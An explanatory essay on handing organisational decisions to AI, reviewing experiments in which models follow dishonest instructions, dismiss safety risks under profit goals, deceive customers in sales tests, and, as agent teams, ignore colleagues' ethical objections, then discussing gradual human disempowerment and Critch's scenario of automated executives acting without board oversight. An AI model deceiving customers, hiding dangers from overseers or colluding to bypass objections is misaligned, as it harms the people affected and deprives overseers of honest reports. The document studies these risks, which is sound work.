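It is much easier to delegate carrying out a task than making the final decision. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic estimated that when businesses built its Claude models into their own software, 77% of their use was automation, where the business hands over a whole task instead of working through it with the model. The figure comes from the company that sells the model, and it measures a share of requests to Claude, not a share of a business's work. The report and the British survey also predate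 the agents of 2026, which can work alone for much longer, so businesses have probably delegated more tasks since then.

A decision issued in an official's name may have been made by software. Australia's government uses a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to set how much home care an older person receives. Humans carry out the assessments but aren't allowed to correct the program's result, even when it is wrong, according to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026). The Centre for Public Integrity, a research institute, warned in November 2026 that the tool often underestimates what people need and that the government risks repeating Robodebt.

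The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended a clear route of appeal against automated decisions, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit them. The government accepted the recommendations at least in principle, but by November 2026 it had not said when it would publish a draft law. In September, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when software has made a decision, explain it and review it on request. Even with these measures, the public would not know how much the assessors decide unless an auditor counted how often staff overrule the software and found out what happens to those who do.

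## How language models behave when given an organisation's objective

A pricing program learns from profit figures, but a company can give a language model its objective in plain English. Suppose the dye works has a model write the daily reports that the foreman used to write, and tells it to maximise profit. The foreman had the same instruction, but he also fished in the river on Sundays, so he might have told the directors about dead fish even when they would rather not have known. Several recent experiments help show whether a model would do the same.

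### Asking without saying how

The outcome depends partly on the people who give the instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people to report ten rolls of a die, at one cent per point reported. The rolls totalled 35 points, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

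| How participants produced the report | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Picked one of three sets of example reports to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one. Turning a dial towards profit instead leaves the method to the machine, so the person can avoid feeling like a liar. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated in almost the same pattern as in the first.

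The figure for the dial may overstate how many people meant to cheat, because any setting short of full accuracy counted as dishonest. Someone who moves the dial by one notch may not think they are asking for a lie. But the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

Managers often give staff a goal without telling them how to reach it. Wells Fargo's executives, for instance, set sales goals and left the branches to work out how to meet them. A manager who gives a language model a goal can be just as ignorant of how the model reaches it.

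### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

When participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating on the die rolls. They didn't clearly ask for more cheating from machines than from people, but the machines and people responded differently. The researchers gave the instructions to GPT-4 and to 975 people who were paid to follow them. They later added GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. They also ran a second version of the task, in which participants declared their earnings and paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross.

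Across the two tasks, people carried out roughly 25 to 40% of the requests to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. If a manager told 100 clerks to do something dishonest, at least 60 would not fully comply, and one of those might tell somebody. Much of that protection disappears when the manager gives the instruction to a model.

Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings. On the die rolls, the three newer models still cheated in most cases after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. The most effective warning was a statement at the end of the user's own instruction that the model was not permitted to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. An employer could add such a line to stop employees from cheating, but will leave it out if it wants the cheating.

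The human figures may overstate how often employees would refuse, because refusing cost these participants a small bonus, while a clerk who refuses may lose her job. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers may have trained later ones to refuse more often.

### One sentence about profit

Companies rarely tell a model to lie. More often they describe its job and add the company's aim. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tests what that addition does. Eight models acted as financial assistant to an invented maker of cleaning products, and each read one of three documents containing a possible warning sign:

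- Recorded injuries had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. The safety coordinator pointed out that four was still below the number that required a report to the board.
- The night shift worked 20% of the hours but had seven of the twelve near-accidents. The plant's safety manager credited the shift with a good habit of reporting them.
- A cleaner's eye-irritation score fell on the boundary between two hazard classes if one took the average, but below it if one took the median. The expert recommended the median.

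Some prompts stated no objective. Others gave the model the primary objective of maximising the company's profitability, with instructions neither to raise routine matters nor to miss serious risks. A third version also described what each kind of mistake would cost. Fifty runs of each combination made 3,600 trials.

The profit instruction raised the share of reports that accepted the reassuring explanation by 6.8 percentage points. Recommendations to tell the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, but only to 66.0% when the prompt spelled out the costs. The models also rated the same facts as less serious.

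More than 99% of the models' written reasoning mentioned the danger, with or without the profit instruction. Without the instruction, 56% used profit as an argument for raising the alarm, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. With it, that share fell to 46%, while the share that used profit to dismiss the risk rose from 24% to 36%. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these figures do describe what a director would read.

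Because the documents were ambiguous, the experiment can't show that the models were wrong to stay quiet. A board might even want fewer reports. But directors can only decide whether to ignore a problem if they hear about it.

Other AI models did most of the grading. Two people checked 100 of the reports and agreed with the AI graders about as well as they agreed with each other. The figures on whether models recommended telling the board are less vulnerable to grading errors, because each model had to state its answer.

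The effect varied widely between models. OpenAI's o4-mini became 20.7 points more likely to accept the reassurance, while Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. With only eight models, a different selection could have noticeably changed the average. In a small follow-up, the effect on o4-mini fell from about 20 points to 3 when it reasoned for longer. When documents described an obvious danger, every model flagged it, whatever its objective.

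### Changing the words of the goal

If a sentence about profit makes a model less cautious, a company might try a different sentence. A further experiment compared several such sentences in four of the models, after removing the advice about routine matters and serious risks. The changes below are relative to prompts with no objective. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect.

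| Objective in the prompt | Change in risk-dismissing judgements | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 points | 0.003 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 points | 0.011 |
| Sound business judgment | +7.2 points | 0.027 |
| Stakeholder-aligned | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points | 0.051 |
| Reasonable diligence | +6.1 points | 0.062 |
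| Safety only | +0.6 points | 0.93 |

Writing "stakeholders" in place of "profit" appeared to help very little. Each wording was tested in only 360 trials, and a rough calculation from the *p*-values gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The true effect of the stakeholder wording could therefore be almost zero, or larger than that of the profit wording. The experiment gives a company no good reason to expect the new word to help, but it doesn't rule that out.

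It is also a narrow test of redirecting an organisation by changing its goal. Unlike the chief executives who signed the Business Roundtable's statement on stakeholders, a model has no bonus to protect, so in one way the new wording had a better chance of changing behaviour here. But a company that had really changed its goal would probably also have changed the rules on what reaches the board. In the main experiment, company policy required the models to report safety trends that "suggest systemic risk", which gave them wide discretion over what to report.

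The models were no more cautious with the safety objective than with no objective. The paper treats this as a sign of misalignment, arguing that a model that simply followed instructions would have become more cautious. But models may already put safety first when given no objective, in which case the sentence about safety adds nothing new, while the sentence about profit pulls them away from their default. Either way, deleting the profit sentence seems to work about as well as replacing it with one about safety.

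A specific rule may do more than either. The most effective warning tested by Köbis and colleagues forbade a particular act, so the model had nothing to weigh against profit. The dye works could likewise require the model to report every dead fish. Such a rule is a constraint rather than a goal, so it covers only the dangers that somebody anticipated.

### Harder selling and newer models

In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested newer models under much stronger commercial pressure. They had eight models sell products such as food supplements, investments and holidays, where the most profitable option was usually the most dangerous for the customer. An AI model played the customer. The prompts ranged from a neutral job description to an order to treat revenue as the only metric and leave out any warning that might delay a purchase.

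Under the strongest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 never seriously harmed or deceived the customer, GPT-5.2 did so in 2% of cases, and the other six models did so in 17% to 41% of cases. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor.

Release dates explain little of this spread, because Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro (32%) and Claude Opus 4.5 all came out in November 2025. How their developers trained them is a more likely cause, so a company can't assume a newer model will resist this kind of pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 also graded the conversations, including its own, but its scores agreed closely with human ratings and showed almost no bias in its own favour.

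Petrova and Burden also report that models did not behave better when the possible harm was greater. In *ManagerBench* (2025), by contrast, every model became less willing to choose a harmful option as the share of people harmed increased. The results may differ because *ManagerBench* told the models how many people a choice would affect, while Petrova and Burden compared separate stories that differed in much more than the severity of the harm. A model that weighs harm sensibly when given a number may still overlook it in a sales conversation.

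### A company staffed by models

A company can also divide a job among several copies of a model. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call such a group an AI organisation if its agents have different roles, communicate and work towards a shared goal. Most of them work at Anthropic, including Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who ran the coherence survey.

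One study compared AI organisations with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten of these, a client asked a consultancy for a plan to meet a goal such as raising profits or cutting costs, in a situation modelled on a case brought by a US federal agency. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow. In the real case, a lender was accused of pursuing growth by discriminating against borrowers. The organisation's agents had roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern. They emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request with a list of the roles, and had to imagine the discussion.

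The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories were more popular, and had to attract as many views as possible. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

The researchers gave each result a business score and an ethics score, each from 0 to 1. For the proposals, an AI grader measured ethics against rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. This ethics score therefore measures how closely the agents followed their developer's standards, which are only one idea of ethics. The researchers didn't need this grader for the software, because they could run it and count the false articles and the missed cases of sepsis.

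With Claude Opus 4.1, the AI organisations scored higher than the single agents on business and lower on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, their average business score was 0.55 higher and their average ethics score 0.48 lower.

Single agents scored higher on ethics than organisations, partly because they refused more requests and a refusal earned full marks. When the researchers removed the refusals, the gap only fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the grader's original scale of 1 to 7. In a task about increasing sales of painkillers, for example, single agents scored 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

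The researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale of 0 to 1, the organisations averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The AI grader's averages were 0.42 and 0.85, so it somewhat overstated a gap that the human raters also found. The human raters were online workers rather than experts in law or ethics.

### Divided tasks and unheard objections

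Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why the organisations did worse. They suggest that dividing the task was one cause. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to project the finances or search the web did not. In the news task, most single agents added safeguards to their programs, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most organisations relied on a language model's predictions and added none. The dye works lost part of its goal in the same way when it told the sales office to count orders without mentioning the vats.

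The other proposed cause is that agents disregarded objections. Agents working on their own part of a proposal ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. When an agent refused to take part, the others therefore finished the job without it. In one attempt at the news task, an agent found a strategy that maximised false stories and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself but approved the strategy without comment.

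Both explanations are plausible, but they are based on reading transcripts, not on testing whether removing each cause shrinks the gap. One result is evidence against the first explanation. The researchers tried 90 consultancy organisations, varying the number of agents from 3 to 16, the structure and the mix of specialists, and these differences mattered little. If narrow roles were the main problem, organisations full of specialists should have done clearly worse. But all 90 divided the work somehow, so the comparison isn't decisive. Giving every agent the whole brief, or stopping agents from dropping a colleague from their emails, would be a more informative test. Adding reviewers did not close the gap.

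### Where the gap closed

The researchers repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. The table shows the AI organisations' average score minus the single agents'.

| Tasks | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

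In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap almost disappeared, along with most of the organisations' business advantage. A company using Opus 4.5 for this kind of work would therefore gain little by replacing one agent with a team. In the news task the gap didn't change, but single agents and organisations both scored about 0.21 higher on ethics than before, so readers of the news service would have seen fewer false stories with either.

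Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models did not show them consistently. This is only mildly reassuring. GPT-4.1 had no clear gap because its single agents also scored badly on ethics. GPT-5-mini's agents had trouble formatting emails correctly, so its organisations did worse at business than its single agents. Since the Claude constitution is not OpenAI's standard, the researchers also graded the proposals against OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some tasks.

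A single change of model removed most of the effect in 11 of the 12 tasks, so the gap measured with Opus 4.1 is a poor guide to the models companies buy now. The news task was the exception, which is a reason to repeat the test with each new model. The test also used invented clients and short briefs, whereas a real consultancy would have more documents to read and a client who might ask awkward questions.

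### What the vendor has already decided

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a vendor's training limits the advice a company can get from a model it buys, however the company words its prompt. Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, compared Meta's small Llama 3.1 model before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and respect certain values. He also tested two commercial models.

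Each model faced 20 business choices. In one, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms and then under three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, competitors and the threat of bankruptcy. He counted a reversal when a model went from usually choosing the cautious option to usually choosing the other one.

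| Model | Choices where it began with the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training in values | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 after training in values | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

In Park's model, training sets a limit on how far a prompt can move the probabilities of a model's answers. If *p* is the probability of the cautious answer to the neutral question, a reversal requires a limit of at least:

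*κ* = ½ ln(½ / *p*) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − *p*))

The threshold for reversing a choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an even chance and the model's usual behaviour. This divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0.51 when *p*, the model's usual probability of choosing cautiously, is 0.90 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a model that is nearly always cautious is much harder to reverse than one that is usually cautious. The trained Llama fitted this pattern, as pressure reversed two of the four choices with the lowest thresholds and none of the nine with the highest.

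The experiment doesn't quite show Park's conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem. It deliberately used simple pressure, and a company might get a different answer by explaining its reasons at length. The untrained Llama's flexibility may also have little value. Even where it began with the cautious option, it chose that option only 58% of the time on average, which is close to chance, so a small nudge could reverse it. The comparison isolates the effect of training only for Llama, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer untrained versions of their models.

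A second test bears more directly on whose goals a company pursues. The two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its rankings and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Neither version gave the five equal weight, and the trained one was hardly closer to doing so. If the directors of the dye works ask such a model to rank their options, they may adopt priorities that nobody at the works chose, and the vendor could change those priorities through an update without the directors voting on it.

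Models can also affect who sits on the board. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had seven models compare versions of the same CV that differed only in the candidate's attitude to AI. All seven tended to reject the version that stressed checking AI's work and keeping people in charge. When GPT-4o played the directors in a simulation, boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of flawed proposals, while sceptical boards approved 14.9%. The simulation is weak evidence about real boards, because the researchers had told the model which attitude to adopt. The hiring result is stronger, but the researchers don't trace it to the vendors' training, and differences in qualifications still mattered in more realistic comparisons.

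Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both So's experiment and Park's, and its behaviour hardly changed in either. This made it one of the safest models in So's experiment and the one that left its buyer the least choice in Park's. The fishermen downstream would welcome an adviser that the works couldn't persuade to be less cautious, but a hospital that has to ration a scarce drug might have good reasons for a decision that its model won't support.

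The hospital can still switch vendors, and so can a company that wants more permissive advice. When a choice risked harming outsiders, pressure reversed GPT-5-mini's recommendation 78% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 11% of the time. As long as vendors differ this much, one vendor's caution will mainly restrain companies that are content with it.

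## Whether organisations stay under human influence when they need fewer people

Suppose the dye works finds a model it can rely on and replaces its dyers, salesmen, clerks and most of its managers with software and machines over ten years. It still has shareholders and customers, and the town can still tax it, but it no longer has a foreman who fishes in the river on Sundays, or staff who might sign a petition or refuse to open the drain at night.

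It is unclear how much influence people would keep if most companies and government offices needed fewer of them. Companies offer some evidence, because people have lived for centuries with organisations that can do more than any individual and have goals that don't quite match people's own.

### Companies as "slow AI"

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "slow AI" in a 2017 talk. He compared them to the AI in a thought experiment that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Stross thought the history of companies could show people what to expect from machines.

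How far the comparison holds depends partly on how capable companies are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: speed (a mind that works much faster than a human one), quality (a mind that thinks better thoughts), and collective (a very powerful combination of lesser minds). According to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, companies come closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than today's human groups. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because it can split the work into pieces that one person can handle. But it can't write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists probably wouldn't have discovered general relativity.

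Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, explained this limit with a simple model in which every employee suggests a strategy and the company uses the best one. If the quality of suggestions averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten averages about 131, the best of 100 about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165, so each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before. Even these figures are optimistic, because the model assumes that employees think independently and that the board can recognise the best idea. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a winning move that an expert commentator first took for a mistake and that a committee of Go players would probably have rejected.

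Companies are also slow to react. They can do a lot of work by dividing it among their staff, but they can't make a decision faster than the people responsible for it. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why companies can be controlled, since even governments can sometimes keep up with them. All these limits come from having human staff, so a company run by AI might not have them.

### An argument that would condemn companies too

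Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used companies to test the usual argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. She sets out the argument in three steps:

- People will probably build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful.
- Those goals will probably be disastrous for people, because nobody knows how to specify what humans want, and more power helps with almost any goal.
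- These systems will be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Companies pursue goals, and one that cared only about revenue might be useful for a while before it became powerful enough to do great harm. Companies also have far more ability and money than any individual. By the same reasoning, we should expect companies to destroy humanity or take over the world. They do cause serious problems, but people don't generally expect either outcome.

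Defenders of the argument about AI could reply that companies are made of people who can rein them in, or that companies aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. Grace accepts that such a reply might work, but defenders would then have to show that AI differs from companies in the relevant way. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would consider it overwhelmingly likely.

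Incoherence is the weakest of these defences, because a muddled company of 10,000 people can still achieve far more than a well-organised company of nine. Limited ability is a better defence, since even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about 2.1 million employees, less than 0.03% of the world's population. A company can add human ability only by hiring more people, who then have to coordinate with everyone already there, whereas an AI developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers can support.

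Grace's comparison also leaves out the most powerful organisations, which are states. Companies are relatively harmless partly because governments don't allow them to keep armies. The East India Company had an army of about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice the size of the British army, and by the early 1800s it had conquered much of India. Modern governments hold thousands of nuclear weapons, and some governments have killed or starved millions of people. The record of states is much less reassuring than that of companies, although no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted for ever.

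The most important defence here is that companies are made of people, because AI could remove that protection without making any organisation smarter or more coherent. If the dye works replaces its staff with models of ordinary ability, it can do no more than before, but nobody inside it will object to an order. Human staff are not a reliable safeguard. Thousands of Wells Fargo employees faked accounts, and the officials who doubted that Robodebt was legal didn't stop it. But some refusals have changed history. In October 1989 the East German security forces in Leipzig did not fire on about 70,000 demonstrators, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later.

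### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling or even seeking power. The first of its six claims is that economies, states and cultures broadly produce what people want, but that nothing guarantees this.

Their second claim is that this alignment comes partly from deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly from institutions' dependence on people to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend the vote, even if its rulers care little about ordinary people.

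| What institutions need from people | What people can do | What could replace people |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike, resign or avoid harmful industries | AI labour |
| Spending | Boycott a company or buy elsewhere | Sales to other automated companies |
| Taxes | Demand a say in return | Taxes on AI profits |
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or let the government fall | Automated surveillance and weapons |
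| Officials' judgement | Soften, delay or question a rule | Software that applies the rule |

The third claim is that people lose influence as AI takes over these roles. Suppose the employees of the dye works strike until the board agrees to install the filter. If the strike stops all work, it costs the firm its £160 daily profit, so the board would do better to pay £30 a day for the filter. If machines can do nine-tenths of the work, the strike costs only about £16 a day, which is less than the filter, so the board can ignore it.

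Votes lose influence less directly. Citizens can still vote, but a government that doesn't need their work, taxes or military service loses less by ignoring an election result or taking away their rights. Kulveit and colleagues also expect politicians to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens might then elect politicians who have little say in the decisions.

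The fourth claim is that AI will follow already harmful incentives more effectively. A company that makes money from addictive videos, for example, could use AI to make them more addictive. The fifth is that losing influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over others. Companies that grow rich by automating can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs, those people can afford to live but depend on the government more than it depends on them.

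The last claim is that if human influence over all these institutions weakens at the same time, people may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens. In the milder version, people are rich by today's standards but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities, which could lead to human extinction.

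Retired people are a problem for this argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet many democracies treat them generously, largely because they vote. But these democracies still need other people's work, and those workers have parents and expect to retire themselves. No democracy has yet governed a population in which hardly anyone works.

### A company that runs itself

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how companies might stop depending on people. Someone starts selling software that can do a manager's job. Companies that buy it can negotiate faster, so they grow and prefer to deal with one another. Other software replaces the engineers. Eventually, automated mines, builders, power companies and factories can get everything they need by trading with one another. Goods are very cheap for a while, and the companies' boards can't tell whether their companies are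 serving people or just keeping them content. The companies then use up or poison things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

In another version, software replaces the engineers before the managers, but the result is the same. Critch argues that the process doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system, because if one company refuses to automate, another will take its business.

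Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the AI systems in this story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. A company's owners want the company to benefit them, or at least not to kill them. If its automated chief executive shared their goals, it would tell the board where things were heading. An assistant that keeps its owners happy from day to day while leading them towards their deaths is a standard example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

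Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an automated chief executive meets the board often at first. Then the board decides that the meetings are slowing the company down and tells the chief executive to carry on without them. The chief executive may warn that it will make more choices the board dislikes, but the board accepts this because its rivals are doing the same. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement.

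They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income it reinvests. If one company reinvests 99%, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people, the second will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold. This supports Christiano's view that the cost is small. But if rivals had driven profits close to zero, spending even a few per cent of revenue on people could bankrupt a company.

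Christiano is right that the story is much less likely if assistants give clear warnings, but current models may not give them. In So's experiment, an instruction to maximise profit made models less likely to recommend telling the board about a danger they had noticed. Even clear warnings may not be enough. The heads of the leading AI companies have publicly warned about their own industry's pace, yet each has been reluctant to slow down much alone. Governments could impose a common rule, and leaders would have a very strong reason to impose one if they received a credible warning that they were about to die.

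Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The estimate is a personal judgement and depends on several steps that nobody has observed.

### What oil money does to governments

Some governments already need their citizens less than others do, because they get most of their income from selling oil and can do without high taxes. Political scientists call these rentier states, because their income is rent from natural resources. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments respond less to citizens they don't depend on, but they cite only one book for this, from 1987, and later research is more divided.

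Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries with larger oil exports relative to the size of their economies had lower democracy scores five years later, after allowing for income, earlier democracy scores and some other differences. The pattern was not limited to the Middle East. Ross estimated that a country as dependent on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10.

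He also found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so citizens have less reason to demand a say. They can also pay for larger security forces. And oil wealth may not bring the changes in education and work that often help people to organise. The first explanation is closest to the argument about AI.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in many ways that researchers can't measure. A kingdom, for example, may have been undemocratic long before anyone found oil there. They therefore followed the same countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and compared changes in oil producers with those in neighbouring countries that had little oil. Across as many as 168 countries, greater reliance on oil and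 minerals did not make countries less democratic, and some estimates suggested it made them slightly more so.

This is a better way to rule out old differences between countries. But for much of the period, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil, so governments still needed other income. That changed in the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries. Jørgen Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil had made countries less likely to become democratic since about 1980. This fits the idea that oil harms democracy by making governments independent of taxpayers, though other things also changed around 1980.

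Oil seems to help autocrats stay in power more than it undermines established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it discovered a major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that a country funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might stay democratic, at least if its democratic institutions were already strong.

Oil revenue replaces only taxes, so rulers of oil states still need soldiers, police and clerks, though they can hire some of them abroad. AI could replace all of these workers, so its effect might be much larger than oil's. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would also have to worry about what those companies wanted.

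### How well institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues give little support for their starting assumption that institutions are already fairly aligned with people. They acknowledge that markets have supported human trafficking and that governments have committed genocide, but argue that even these institutions depended on people, which limited how much harm they could do.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with what the US government did on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Once they allowed for the views of wealthy people and interest groups, the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect. If they are right, average Americans may have less influence to lose than the argument assumes.

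But Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got what they wanted only 53% of the time. Average citizens may therefore often get the policies they want because richer people want them too. That influence would be weak, since it would disappear if the two groups came to want different things. This might well happen if most people lost their jobs while a minority owned the AI.

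Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to work. Slave owners depended on their slaves, who weren't free to refuse. After the plague killed a large part of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, landlords were short of workers. In England wages rose and serfdom faded, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later tied peasants more tightly to the land.

If institutions already serve people badly, automation may take away less than Kulveit and colleagues fear. But weak institutions are also less likely to notice and correct the problem. People who have already lost the freedom to strike or organise have little protection against losing the rest of their influence.

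### A representative for everyone

One proposed remedy is to give everybody an AI representative that can negotiate for them based on their interests. It could read company accounts, vote its owner's shares or reply to a consultation. It might also help people act together, because an organiser could collect conditional pledges from thousands of representatives in a few minutes.

Kulveit and his colleagues recommend AI representatives for individuals, but Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, doubts that they are enough, because companies and governments will have representatives too and can pay for more powerful ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but they are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap AI model might have no chance against an expensive one.

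Even if every representative were equally capable, a company could design its representatives to share information and work towards one goal, while citizens' representatives would have to reconcile millions of different goals. Kulveit thinks citizens' representatives would still help somewhat, and that it would be worse if only companies and states had representatives. He also wants research on how AI systems of unequal ability bargain with one another, but his group has had to cut back its work on this for lack of money.

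Personal representatives would help people use whatever power they still had to change an organisation's payoffs or who runs it. Shareholders could vote more carefully and customers organise boycotts more easily. But a representative couldn't make a strike effective if the company no longer needed the strikers.

### Decisions that only people may make

Another remedy is a law that requires a human to make certain decisions, such as dismissing staff, stopping a benefit or using a weapon. Voters or shareholders can then replace a human who decides badly. But that person needs enough time and authority. If a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a day and an official needs three minutes for each, she can review 160 in eight hours, or 1.6%. If she approves the rest without reading them, she has no real influence over them.

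Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mainly as stopgaps. The more money a company could save by ignoring a rule, the harder it will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt the rules, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence.

The rules are most valuable for decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose an AI system makes a million irreversible decisions, any mistake would cause permanent harm, and mistakes are independent. To have a 99% chance of avoiding permanent harm, the system could average no more than about one mistake per 100 million decisions. If people could reverse all but 100 of the decisions, it could average about one mistake per 10,000 on those 100 and have the same chance. The system therefore doesn't need to be as closely aligned if people keep the power to reverse most of its decisions.

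Real mistakes often share a cause, as they did in Robodebt, so the true figures could be better or worse. People also make mistakes, and may fail to notice that a decision needs reversing. But a company could still use this reasoning to choose which decisions to leave to people. The dye works might let software set prices, which the company can change the next day, but require the directors to approve anything that could poison the river for decades.

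### Companies without people

The law might also need to settle who is liable when an AI agent signs a contract or causes an accident. One option is to put each agent in a separate legal entity, such as a company with its own money and insurance, so that victims have someone to sue. People could then still change payoffs, because a court could fine the entity or take its assets. This would work only if the entity had enough assets and the agent changed its behaviour to avoid losing them.

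In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems with the right to own property and make contracts could gain from peaceful trade with humans, and so would have less reason to fight them. Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about a gradual loss of human influence, instead suggest restricting AI ownership of assets. Trade might well prevent a sudden conflict, but it could also speed up that gradual loss as AI systems came to own more of the economy.

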